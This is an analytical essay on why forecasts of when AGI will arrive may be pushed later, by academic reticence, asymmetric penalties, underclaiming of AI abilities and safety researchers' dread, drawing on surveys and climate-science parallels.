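# Incentives That Push Forecasts of Advanced AI Later

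## What an AI timeline is and how an incentive can bend one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. People argue most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide how quickly to prepare. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 until then, so arguments about timelines often turn into arguments about the people who make them. A familiar accusation is that those who expect AGI soon stand to gain money or attention by saying so. A less familiar one is that people give later dates than the evidence supports because they dread what AGI would bring, fear looking alarmist, or have careers or interests tied to deflating hype.

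### What a timeline contains

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years. The spread is usually lopsided, because AGI could arrive next year at the earliest but could slip by decades. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2070. Her median forecast is the 50% date, 2034, but the single most likely year may well be earlier, say 2031. She could truthfully tell a reporter "possibly by 2028", "most likely 2031", "around 2034" or "I wouldn't be sure of it before 2070". A forecaster who wants to sound bold or sober therefore has some room to do so without lying, so it is fairer to compare forecasts by their medians.

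A median forecast date depends on how AGI is defined and on whether the forecast assumes that it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers, collected between 20 April and 11 May. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The survey asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80% and, assuming that it does happen, gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance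 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions over short periods, also said 80% and gave a median date of 2047.

The figure of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Including it lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to 40% (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. This estimate is crude because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's probability distribution, but by this estimate the condition makes the median earlier by most of a decade.

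The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. They were influenced most by a November report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR's researchers estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as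 saying that his median for the automated researcher had been about 2030 until then. Zvi himself puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

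The AI Futures team gave an earlier date than the institute's panel even though its target, beating top experts, requires more skill than beating the 90th percentile. Some of the gap does come from the conditions, since the panel had to allow for regulation and for its own members' slowness to agree, and it answered half a year before METR reported. Much of the rest looks like disagreement over evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that OpenAI, on a metric similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its rate of progress, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle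 the matter, which leaves room for motives to influence forecasts. They also have no obvious group of experts to defer to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of experts and concludes that each has weaknesses and that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable.

### The definition moves the date

The wording of a question may shift an honest forecast by decades. The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results of the latest round, from December 2024. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation will be automated by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close together. AI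 Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart, but suspects that the questions' definitions and phrasing play a part.

In early October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is too small to rely on. Someone who says AGI is here and someone who says it is 25 years away may still agree on every fact about current systems.

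The meanings of "long" and "short" also change over time. At an October 2026 conference described in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), Helen Toner, who runs the research institution CSET, said, "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." A forecaster whom colleagues call a sceptic today may predict a date that would have made her an enthusiast ten years ago.

### Where a pressure gets in

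A forecaster's belief is what she thinks, and her report is what she says or publishes. An incentive is an outside reward or penalty, such as money, status or a job, that depends on which date she gives. The simplest way an incentive can skew a forecast is by changing the report without changing the belief. Hassabis has described something close to this in himself. According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He was talking about tone, and nothing suggests that he changed a forecast date.

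Researchers often ask people what others will answer because this weakens the pull of the socially acceptable reply, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute's AGI question is somewhat similar, since it concerns what the panel will agree on. But this wording could also push forecasts later. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035, and expects her colleagues to be slow to admit it, should answer with a date after 2035.

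Motivated reasoning acts earlier, while the forecaster is still forming a belief. It means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing, so a forecaster can report a belief honestly and still be wrong. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made an unusual admission when it wrote that its members were possibly "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" in choosing the numbers for their model. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before he set some of his numbers. Wanting to confirm what one has already said is a milder motive than wanting money or peace of mind, but it also affects forecasts through judgement calls about quantities that nobody can measure well.

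A selection effect is a skew in the forecasts the public sees that comes from who enters a group or who speaks. It can occur even when no individual's forecast is bent. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The survey team thinks researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at those venues. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, which seems likely, the median comes out too late even if every respondent answered sincerely. Selection can also favour early dates. Mother Jones describes the nonprofits that dominate talk of "AI safety" as a small world whose members mainly fear existential risks, and people who find such risks remote have little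 reason to join.

Selection can also bias the evidence before any forecaster sees it. METR measured how much AI speeds up programmers and found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. According to the AI Futures Project, METR considers those numbers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

### A professor who says 30

Suppose a professor privately expects AGI in 10 years but publicly says 30. An incentive appears to have changed what she reports but not what she believes. Perhaps she wants to satisfy a grant committee or avoid her colleagues' disapproval. If so, her answer should move closer to 10 years when she can give it anonymously or has to bet real money on it.

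A professor affected by motivated reasoning would say 30 years in public and to her husband, and would bet on it. She would have said 10 if she had weighed the same evidence with no stake in the answer. An anonymous survey would not reveal this bias, because she believes her own forecast. Detecting it would require watching how she handles evidence, for instance whether she is more skeptical of results that suggest an earlier date than of results that suggest a later one.

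With a selection effect, she says 10 years to anyone who asks, but she turns down interviews. If she works in a department of ten, where five professors expect AGI in 10 years and five in 30, the median forecast is 20 years. If four of the five who say 10 avoid journalists, the public hears from only six professors, and their median is 30 years, even though all six told the truth.

The gap between her two forecasts may also have an innocent explanation. In private she might have meant a system in a laboratory, and in public one that has replaced most office workers. Or 10 years might be her median and 30 the point at which she would be nearly sure. Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey moved by 56 years when the question changed, nearly three times her gap, and fear of colleagues probably doesn't explain that. Anyone who accuses her of shading her forecast should first check that both numbers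 refer to the same milestone and the same probability. People who accuse real forecasters of shading their timelines, whether earlier or later, often don't check this.

### The pressures toward near dates, and the question they raise

Critics have long alleged that incentives push forecasts toward near dates, for example in a 2019 dispute over the essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, lists incentives to talk about human extinction. Some companies that train large models, he writes, have used fear to push governments into burdening their competitors. A few entrepreneurs use it to interest investors, on the reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm also attracts attention easily, lets a company or a legislator play the saviour, and can create customers for businesses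 that help others comply with new rules. Ng also describes how praise for a mild warning leads to a stronger one, after which the speaker feels bound to stay consistent, so that praise for what people say ends up changing what they believe. He does not discuss dates, but most of these incentives also favour near ones, since a danger five years off attracts more money and attention than one fifty years off. A sincere sense of urgency, of the kind Hassabis acknowledged, can also favour near dates. Ng does not measure how strong these pressures are, and he concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess.

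Ng also declares a stake of his own, as a strong supporter of open-source AI, which he thinks alarm has harmed. His method therefore works on sceptics too. An academic may lose standing by naming an early date, a safety researcher may find one distressing, and a company or an official may have plans that depend on a late one. It is easy to establish that such pressures exist, since almost everyone has some motive, but harder to establish whether they are strong enough to move dates by years and whether they offset the ones Ng lists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress and found that most had been too slow. Company leaders were the main exception, and their forecasts were only a little too fast. Hype alone would not produce that pattern, though forecasters' honest surprise at the pace of progress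 might. Even if the two sets of pressures were equally strong, they might act on different people, so the average forecast could be about right while nearly every individual forecast was wrong.

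## Academics and the fear of seeming alarmist

Academics have less to gain than company founders do from announcing that AGI is near, and they may have something to lose. A professor who predicts it within ten years risks looking gullible to the people who review her papers and grant applications. If she understates or withholds an alarming conclusion for fear of seeming alarmist, she is showing reticence. The idea comes from climate science, where researchers can compare decades of forecasts with what happened. The evidence about AI is thinner and consists mostly of researchers' recollections and habits that show in what they publish.

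### Reticence and ordinary caution

Scientists have good reasons to be careful. A cautious forecaster admits how uncertain she is, adds caveats and waits for strong evidence before she changes her mind. This should not push her predicted dates later, because she treats evidence for earlier and later dates with the same care. Suppose two new results appear, one suggesting that AGI is closer than she thought and the other that it is further away. A cautious forecaster waits for someone to replicate both, while a reticent one waits only for a replication of the first and mentions the second in her next talk.

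Some scientific habits make it hard to tell caution from reticence. In a standard statistical test, a researcher assumes there is no effect unless that would make her data very surprising. She accepts missing some real effects so that she rarely announces a false one. This works well for a new drug, because "it does nothing" is a sensible starting assumption. Forecasts of AGI have no equivalent assumption. "Not before 2060" is as definite a claim as "before 2030" and needs as much support, but people tend to treat the later date as needing no defence.

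### What climate scientists noticed

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the climate modeller James Hansen recalls testifying in a lawsuit that carmakers brought against California's air regulator. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing as usual. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who had publicly agreed with him. He could not think of one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

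Hansen had encountered the same gap in the late 1980s, after he told Congress that human-made gases had started a period of strong warming. Participants at a scientific conference told a reporter that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming was probably there. It bothered them that a scientist was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. Hansen thought his differences with them were as much about reluctance to speak as about how to interpret the science.

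Hansen thinks that people who raised the alarm were penalized for it. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the seas by several metres. Hansen noticed that other scientists treated those who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believes that the scientists who played down the danger also won more research money. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and singled out parts of the paper for criticism. He also thinks scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about failing to warn of a real danger, because the embarrassment of a false alarm would come sooner.

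Hansen concedes that these matters are subjective and that he could not see how to prove his case. He also had a personal stake, since reticence would explain why so few colleagues backed him in public. An article on BioEd Online reports that his views dismayed other scientists, who disliked his impatience with scientific caution, so some of the silence he noticed may have been disagreement.

Six years later, *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) collected published comparisons between later measurements and the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than any of the models had simulated, and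 none of the IPCC's projections allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost releases. Temperatures rose roughly as forecast. The IPCC's first report projected temperatures and sea levels that proved too high, but over the whole record the panel's projections were usually either about right or too low. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

Brysse and colleagues point out that a general fear of being wrong would not explain such a pattern, because scientists who disliked all errors equally would have no reason to err on the low side. Scientists who do err on the low side must fear overstatement more than understatement. Their example is from 1992, when NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused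 the agency of crying wolf to create a panic, and a NASA spokesman said that it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the ones in the IPCC's report.

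Outside attacks cannot fully explain scientists' caution. In the 1980s many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, though no industry or political party cared about the answer. Brysse and colleagues conclude that scientists' own ideals of restraint and dispassion make them ask for more evidence when a conclusion is alarming. They suspect that the effect is stronger in groups. For its 2007 report, the IPCC could not agree on how fast ice might start to flow off Antarctica and Greenland, so it left future changes in that flow out of its projection of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

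Brysse and colleagues admit that they had only a small set of projections and that other causes could produce the same pattern. When a process speeds up, for instance, forecasters who extrapolate from its recent pace will underestimate it even if they have no fear of seeming alarmist. That explanation also fits AI, where progress has been faster than most forecasters expected.

A later check found only a small understatement overall. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that two of the university's researchers compared the IPCC's 1996 projection with about 30 years of satellite measurements. The panel had expected the sea to rise by almost 8 centimetres, and it rose by 9. But the panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the rest by roughly 1. The understatement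 was in the part that scientists understood least, and an error in the other direction hid about half of it. If AI researchers are reticent, one would expect them to understate most where they have the least data, for instance on how far AI will speed up its own development.

Carmakers and oil companies stood to gain from low estimates of global warming, whereas many AI companies gain when people believe their technology is about to transform the world. An academic who predicts that advanced AI will arrive soon may therefore seem to be promoting these companies as well as being alarmist, which gives her two reasons to avoid such a forecast.

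### Why the safest date is a late one

Even a clear-headed, courageous forecaster has reason to shift her predicted date if she expects an error in one direction to harm her more than an equally large error in the other. Economists call this an asymmetric loss.

Suppose a professor has to give a single number, r, for the years until AGI. If AGI takes longer than r, she has named too early a date, and she pays 3 units of embarrassment for each year of the gap. If AGI comes sooner than r, she has named too late a date and pays 1 unit a year. Write F(r) for the probability that she privately gives to AGI arriving within r years. Now consider what happens if she moves her answer one year later:

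- With probability 1 − F(r), AGI arrives after the date she named, and the extra year saves her 3 units.
- With probability F(r), AGI arrives before that date, and the extra year costs her 1 unit.

She should keep moving her answer later as long as 3 × (1 − F(r)) is greater than F(r). The two are equal when F(r) = 3/4, so her best report is her 75th percentile, the date by which she thinks AGI has a 75% chance of having arrived. More generally, if the penalty for each year of error is a when she is too early and b when she is too late, she should report the date where F(r) = a/(a + b). When the penalties are equal, this is her median. Clive Granger derived the rule in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969).

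The more uncertain she is, the more years the shading adds. Suppose her belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, with a median of 10 years and a log-spread (the standard deviation of that logarithm) of 1. She then gives about a two-thirds chance that AGI will take between 4 and 27 years. The 75th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations above its middle, so she reports 10 × e^0.674, or about 19.6 years, nearly double her median. The table shows what she would report for other cost ratios, along with the reports of a more confident colleague with the same median.

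| Cost of a year too early, relative to a year too late | Percentile she reports | Report with log-spread 1 | Report with log-spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 67th | 15.4 years | 12.4 years |
| 3 | 75th | 19.6 years | 14.0 years |
| 5 | 83rd | 26.3 years | 16.2 years |
| 9 | 90th | 36.0 years | 19.0 years |

If a professor privately expects AGI in 10 years, with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural-log scale, saying 30 would make sense if the penalty for forecasting too early were a little over six times the penalty for forecasting too late. That ratio is high but not absurd for someone without a permanent post.

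A professor gains less from shading a forecast than the shift in dates suggests. If forecasting too early is penalized three times as heavily as forecasting too late, the expected penalty is about 29 units for an honest forecast of 10 years and about 25 for a shaded forecast of 19.6. Even a modest preference for candour could outweigh that difference. The incentive should therefore have more effect on people who care little about which date they give than on people who have thought hard about what they want to say.

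When an academic forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, her colleagues are skeptical long before anyone knows whether she is right. If she says 5 years and is wrong, she will still be at work when people find out, but if she says 40, she will probably have retired. If AGI arrives much sooner than she said, most of her colleagues will have been wrong with her. These pressures increase the relative penalty for early dates, though nobody seems to have measured by how much, and the ratio of three is only an illustration.

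The result also limits what anyone can infer from a one-sided record. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2008), Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann showed that standard tests of whether forecasters are rational become unreliable if forecasters dislike one kind of error even slightly more than the other. In survey forecasts of economic growth, they found that much of the apparent irrationality could come from the testers' assumption that forecasters dislike both kinds equally. Similarly, a long run of AI forecasts that prove too late could reflect sensible people protecting themselves, motivated reasoning, or honest surprise.

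### The AI winters

AI researchers have a particular reason to fear that predicting early dates will harm their funding and reputations. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funders lost patience in the 1970s, notably in Britain after the mathematician James Lighthill's scathing 1973 report, and again in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed. Researchers call these periods the AI winters. Afterwards, many preferred to describe their work as machine learning or pattern recognition, and for a long time a scientist who talked about human-level machines risked sounding like a crank.

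A commenter in the 2019 dispute over *The AI Timelines Scam* argued that long timelines were the dominant view in the AI community, while people associated short ones with hype. According to the commenter, many researchers, especially those who had lived through the AI winters, feared that the field would lose credibility and money if the hype collapsed, and so they regarded long timelines as suitably sceptical and more scientifically respectable. The commenter listed public statements by the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Fear of another winter may not have been the reason for these statements, since all four may simply have believed them.

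Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, tried to explain why researchers might stay calm together in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He describes an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, and that AGI will have no such alarm because each sign of progress will be open to argument.

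He also describes a conference panel at which speakers had agreed that AGI was decades away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored 50 or 60%. Yudkowsky took the hesitation as a sign that their forecasts did not rest on any detailed model of the progress in between. His suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to people who confidently say AGI is five years away. The smoke experiment is even weaker evidence, since it measured what strangers did in a few minutes, not what specialists concluded over years.

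The most direct testimony comes from a researcher who recalled, in an online discussion, that in 2016 they gave about a 20% chance to what people now call the scaling hypothesis, the idea that developers could reach AGI mostly by enlarging existing kinds of systems, without major new ideas. The researcher remembered strong social pressure from academic peers against giving it even 20%, and against taking AGI seriously at all. This pressure made it harder to feel what the 20% implied, and the researcher moved into safety work later than they otherwise would have.

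On this account, the pressure affected how seriously the researcher took their own estimate more than what they said, so an anonymous survey would not have corrected for it. But the researcher's median date for AGI was still after 2035, and they gave other reasons for that date, including a belief that AGI would need vastly more computing power than anyone had. People are also bad at recalling their past motives accurately, especially once events have made one motive look better than another.

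The AI winters frightened researchers, but they also gave them good reason to distrust early dates. Simon's twenty years ended in 1985 with nothing close to what he had promised. Another participant in the discussion about scaling thinks he was wrong to dismiss AGI until about 2018. He still thinks he would have been right to give the few accurate early forecasters only a little credence, since dozens of others had been just as confident and wrong. This distrust becomes reticence when a researcher keeps applying it to new evidence mainly because her colleagues do, and it is hard to tell from outside when that happens. A participant in the 2019 dispute admitted six years later to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and concluded that the boosters had been right about the direction of events, whatever their incentives.

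### Researchers who make AI look weak

Academics who never forecast when advanced AI will arrive can still push other people's forecasts later by describing AI systems as weaker than the evidence shows. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, called this underclaiming in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), which examines research on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

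His clearest example concerns a reading test called SQuAD. In 2017 two researchers, Jia and Liang, showed that they could fool AI systems, though not people, by automatically adding sentences to the passages. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. Two years later a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 on that version, roughly halving the error. Other researchers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems, including in an award-winning 2020 paper that used it to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave.

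Bowman then took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis of its flaws was nearly three years, though it was two years in a similar check of a later conference that year. Careful analysis takes time, and Bowman accepts that some delay is justified. But the choice of model could change the conclusion. On one set of Winograd schemas, the puzzles that Yudkowsky's panellist had chosen as safely out of reach, BERT did slightly worse than chance. A newer model called DeBERTa, which researchers could generally have studied with the same methods, got 96% right.

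Underclaiming can also come from stretching a sound argument. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts this under that definition, but he notes that one cannot predict from it how well such a system will translate or answer questions. Other authors cite it as though one could. He also objects to how researchers report scores on test sets that consist only of questions some model got wrong. That model scores zero however good it is, and a careful person could too, because people often disagree about the right answer.

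None of these authors was forecasting AGI, but a made-up example shows how their descriptions could push a forecast later. Suppose AI ability starts at zero in 2015 and rises by 10 points a year, and AGI requires 100 points, so it arrives in 2025. By 2021 the true level is 60, but a forecaster who mistakes results from 2018 for the current state of the art thinks it is 30. If she knows the true pace, she expects AGI in 2028, three years late. If she instead estimates the pace from the 30 points apparently gained in six years, she expects 5 points a year and forecasts 2035, which is ten years late even though she has been honest.

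Bowman thinks researchers are trying to correct for hype and overshooting. Impressive results in natural language processing had repeatedly proved brittle, which embarrassed the field, and researchers reacted by making pessimistic claims that were no better supported. He suspects that some also hope to discourage harmful uses of AI by stressing its limits. He thinks this can easily backfire, because a company that sees its system working will stop believing the researchers who told it otherwise, even when they correctly say that the system is biased. He acknowledges that overclaiming is also a problem, and thinks it is worst in company publicity and the press.

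When Bowman shared a draft online, a commenter accepted his criticism of particular papers but disagreed about the cause. The commenter argued that academics underclaim in many fields where there is little hype to manage, often because an author who has invented a new method needs the existing ones to have a problem. One of Bowman's own examples was a paper that cited the 2017 result to introduce a method presented as a fix. It would be odd for people worried about hype to declare that AI cannot do something and then present an AI that can. In another case, a review article, the commenter suspected that the writers had carelessly copied an old description without checking that it still held.

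Another commenter gave a clearer example, Delphi, a system for making moral judgements. Its developers reported that it was 91% accurate and that the general-purpose model GPT-3 scored 52%, close to chance. GPT-3 reached about 84% when they put a few examples in its prompt, but their abstract did not mention the higher score.

Bowman largely conceded the point. He said an earlier draft had given a similar account of motives, and agreed that his framing was a little too charitable to some authors. The published version still describes underclaiming as often a response to hype.

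The dispute matters for timelines because the two motives affect readers differently. Researchers who are correcting for hype play down AI in general, which moves forecasts later. Researchers who are promoting their own work understate the old system's abilities and overstate the new one's, which makes progress look faster than it is. Delphi led GPT-3 by 39 points on the comparison in the abstract and by about 7 on the fairer one, and someone who took the first figure at face value might well expect AGI sooner. But people who forecast AGI care most about general-purpose systems, which are usually what the inventor of a specialised method wants to beat. Self-promotion therefore probably moves forecasts somewhat later overall, although less reliably than an effort to counter hype would. The commenter's explanation fits more of Bowman's examples and doesn't require anyone to fear seeming alarmist,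 so the examples are better evidence that the literature lags behind the systems than that academics are reticent.

### The rewards for raising the alarm

Academics can also profit from alarm. Another participant in the 2019 dispute argued that universities and nonprofits have even stronger incentives than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because they sell advice, which people want more of when the stakes are high. Climate sceptics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating for the same reason. By early 2022 one foundation had given more than $200 million to research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

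A field and its members can face opposite incentives. Hansen allowed that warnings about global warming might have brought more money to climate research, but he was sure that they had not helped individuals like Mercer. The first few people to raise an alarm may suffer for it, while their colleagues later collect the grants. Defenders of reticence also have a better argument than the one about money. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, describe the standard reply to Hansen, that scientists who hold back protect their credibility for the occasions when they need it. In that case reticence would serve the public as well as the scientist, but it would still make published forecasts too late, and readers who do not know about it cannot allow for it.

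Warnings about AI have become much more respectable since May 2023, when many leading figures in the field signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, about two-thirds of them academics. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a professor who voices concern shares the majority view of that group.

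However, people can worry about the dangers of AI without expecting AGI soon. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, since the two groups add up to 119%. An academic can therefore win attention by warning about AI while still forecasting that AGI is far away, so the rewards for alarm need not make her forecast earlier.

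Field explains the doubters' views by their unfamiliarity with the arguments for concern rather than by fear. On a five-point scale of agreement that AGI was too far away to worry about, academics averaged 3.2 and safety researchers 1.9. Academics were also much less familiar with the arguments. About 70% of them knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different aims would all tend to pursue things like self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they had never looked into the subject because it was disreputable, which would be an indirect effect of the AI winters. They may just as easily have judged it unpromising and worked on something else. Only 10% of the people Field invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the exact percentages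 deserve little weight.

Changes in survey answers over time are better evidence of whether academics have been hiding early dates. Field quotes a median answer of 2061 from an earlier AI Impacts survey that asked researchers when AI would exceed human performance. In the December 2024 round, the corresponding date was 2042. If researchers had privately expected AGI soon but feared to say so, we would expect them to give early dates in surveys, where colleagues cannot see who answered what, and late dates only in public. But their survey answers were also late, and then moved about two decades earlier. Most of those researchers probably believed what they said and then changed their minds. Peer pressure could still have shaped their beliefs, as the researcher who gave scaling 20% suspected, but few of them can have been hiding a forecast of 2030.

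The penalty for an early date may have shrunk or, in some circles, reversed. In the small Cybernews survey of October 2026, nearly half of the researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within two years. A colleague who predicts 2060 may have to defend that date more than one who predicts 2030. By the same rule as before, someone who expects the penalty for a late date to be three times the penalty for an early one would report the 25th percentile of her belief. For the professor with a median of 10 years and a log-spread of 1, that is about 5 years.

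## Safety researchers, dread and the wish for more time

AI safety researchers, who try to stop advanced AI from causing harm, often work among colleagues who expect AGI soon, so predicting an early date is less embarrassing for them than for most academics. But many safety researchers think AGI could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, which makes an early date painful to believe. They might therefore look harder for reasons to expect a later one.

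### Three reasons to hope for a late date

A safety researcher with young children may dread AGI because she thinks it might kill them, and she feels better if she can believe it is fifty years away.

A safety researcher may also want more years for research. Suppose she thinks it will take 20 years to learn how to make AGI safe. She then expects things to go well if AGI arrives in 30 years and badly if it arrives in 10. A colleague who thinks this will take two years has much less reason to hope that AGI arrives late, even if unsafe AI frightens him just as much.

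Her career is a third reason. Perhaps she has spent ten years on a mathematical theory of how intelligent agents reason, and nobody will be able to apply it for another 15. If AGI arrives in five years, most of that work will be wasted. This would bother her even if she thought AGI would be harmless.

A researcher may choose slow work without believing that AGI will arrive late. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI within ten years. She could work on a quick project that does 1 unit of good if AGI arrives by then and none otherwise, or on a theory that does 2 units of good if AGI takes longer and none otherwise. The quick project does 0.6 units of good on average and the theory 0.8, so she should work on the theory even though she thinks AGI will probably arrive before it is ready.

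However, a choice like this can gradually become a belief. In *Mindful Economics*, a review of research on why people believe what they would like to be true, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) describe how people infer their views from their past actions, because they remember what they did better than why they did it. After five years of writing grant applications and supervising doctoral students, the researcher may remember that she bet on a late date and forget that she thought it was a long shot. Bénabou and Tirole also expect people to deceive themselves more when they have more to lose, for example when their specialised skills would be worthless if the bad news were true.

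In a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated a settlement over a traffic accident. Some learned which side they would represent before they read the case file, and the two sides then made very different predictions of what the judge had decided. Those who learned it after reading the file disagreed much less. Most AI researchers are in the position of the first group, because they already have a research programme to protect when they read each new result.

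### How a belief can be comforting

Economists usually assume that people want accurate beliefs because accurate beliefs lead to better decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, added that people also feel happier today if they expect a good future. In their model, a person holds the beliefs that make her happiest on average over her life, after allowing for the bad decisions her optimism will cause. They assume that this happens subconsciously, so she doesn't know her beliefs are skewed.

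A much simpler model shows how this could affect a timeline. Let p be the probability of AGI within 15 years that the evidence supports, and q the probability that a researcher actually believes. D measures how much it distresses her to believe that AGI is near, and k measures how much it costs her to act on a false belief. Without noticing, she settles on the value of q that minimises

D·q + k(q − p)²

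The first term is her distress, which rises steadily with q. The second is the cost of her mistakes, which depends on the square of the gap between q and p, so small errors cost her very little and large ones a lot. Each small reduction in q saves her D per unit of probability and costs her 2k(p − q) per unit in worse decisions. She stops when the two are equal, which gives

q = p − D/2k

If p = 0.5, D = 1 and k = 2.5, she believes the chance is 0.3. Her total loss is then 0.4, compared with 0.5 if she had believed the evidence.

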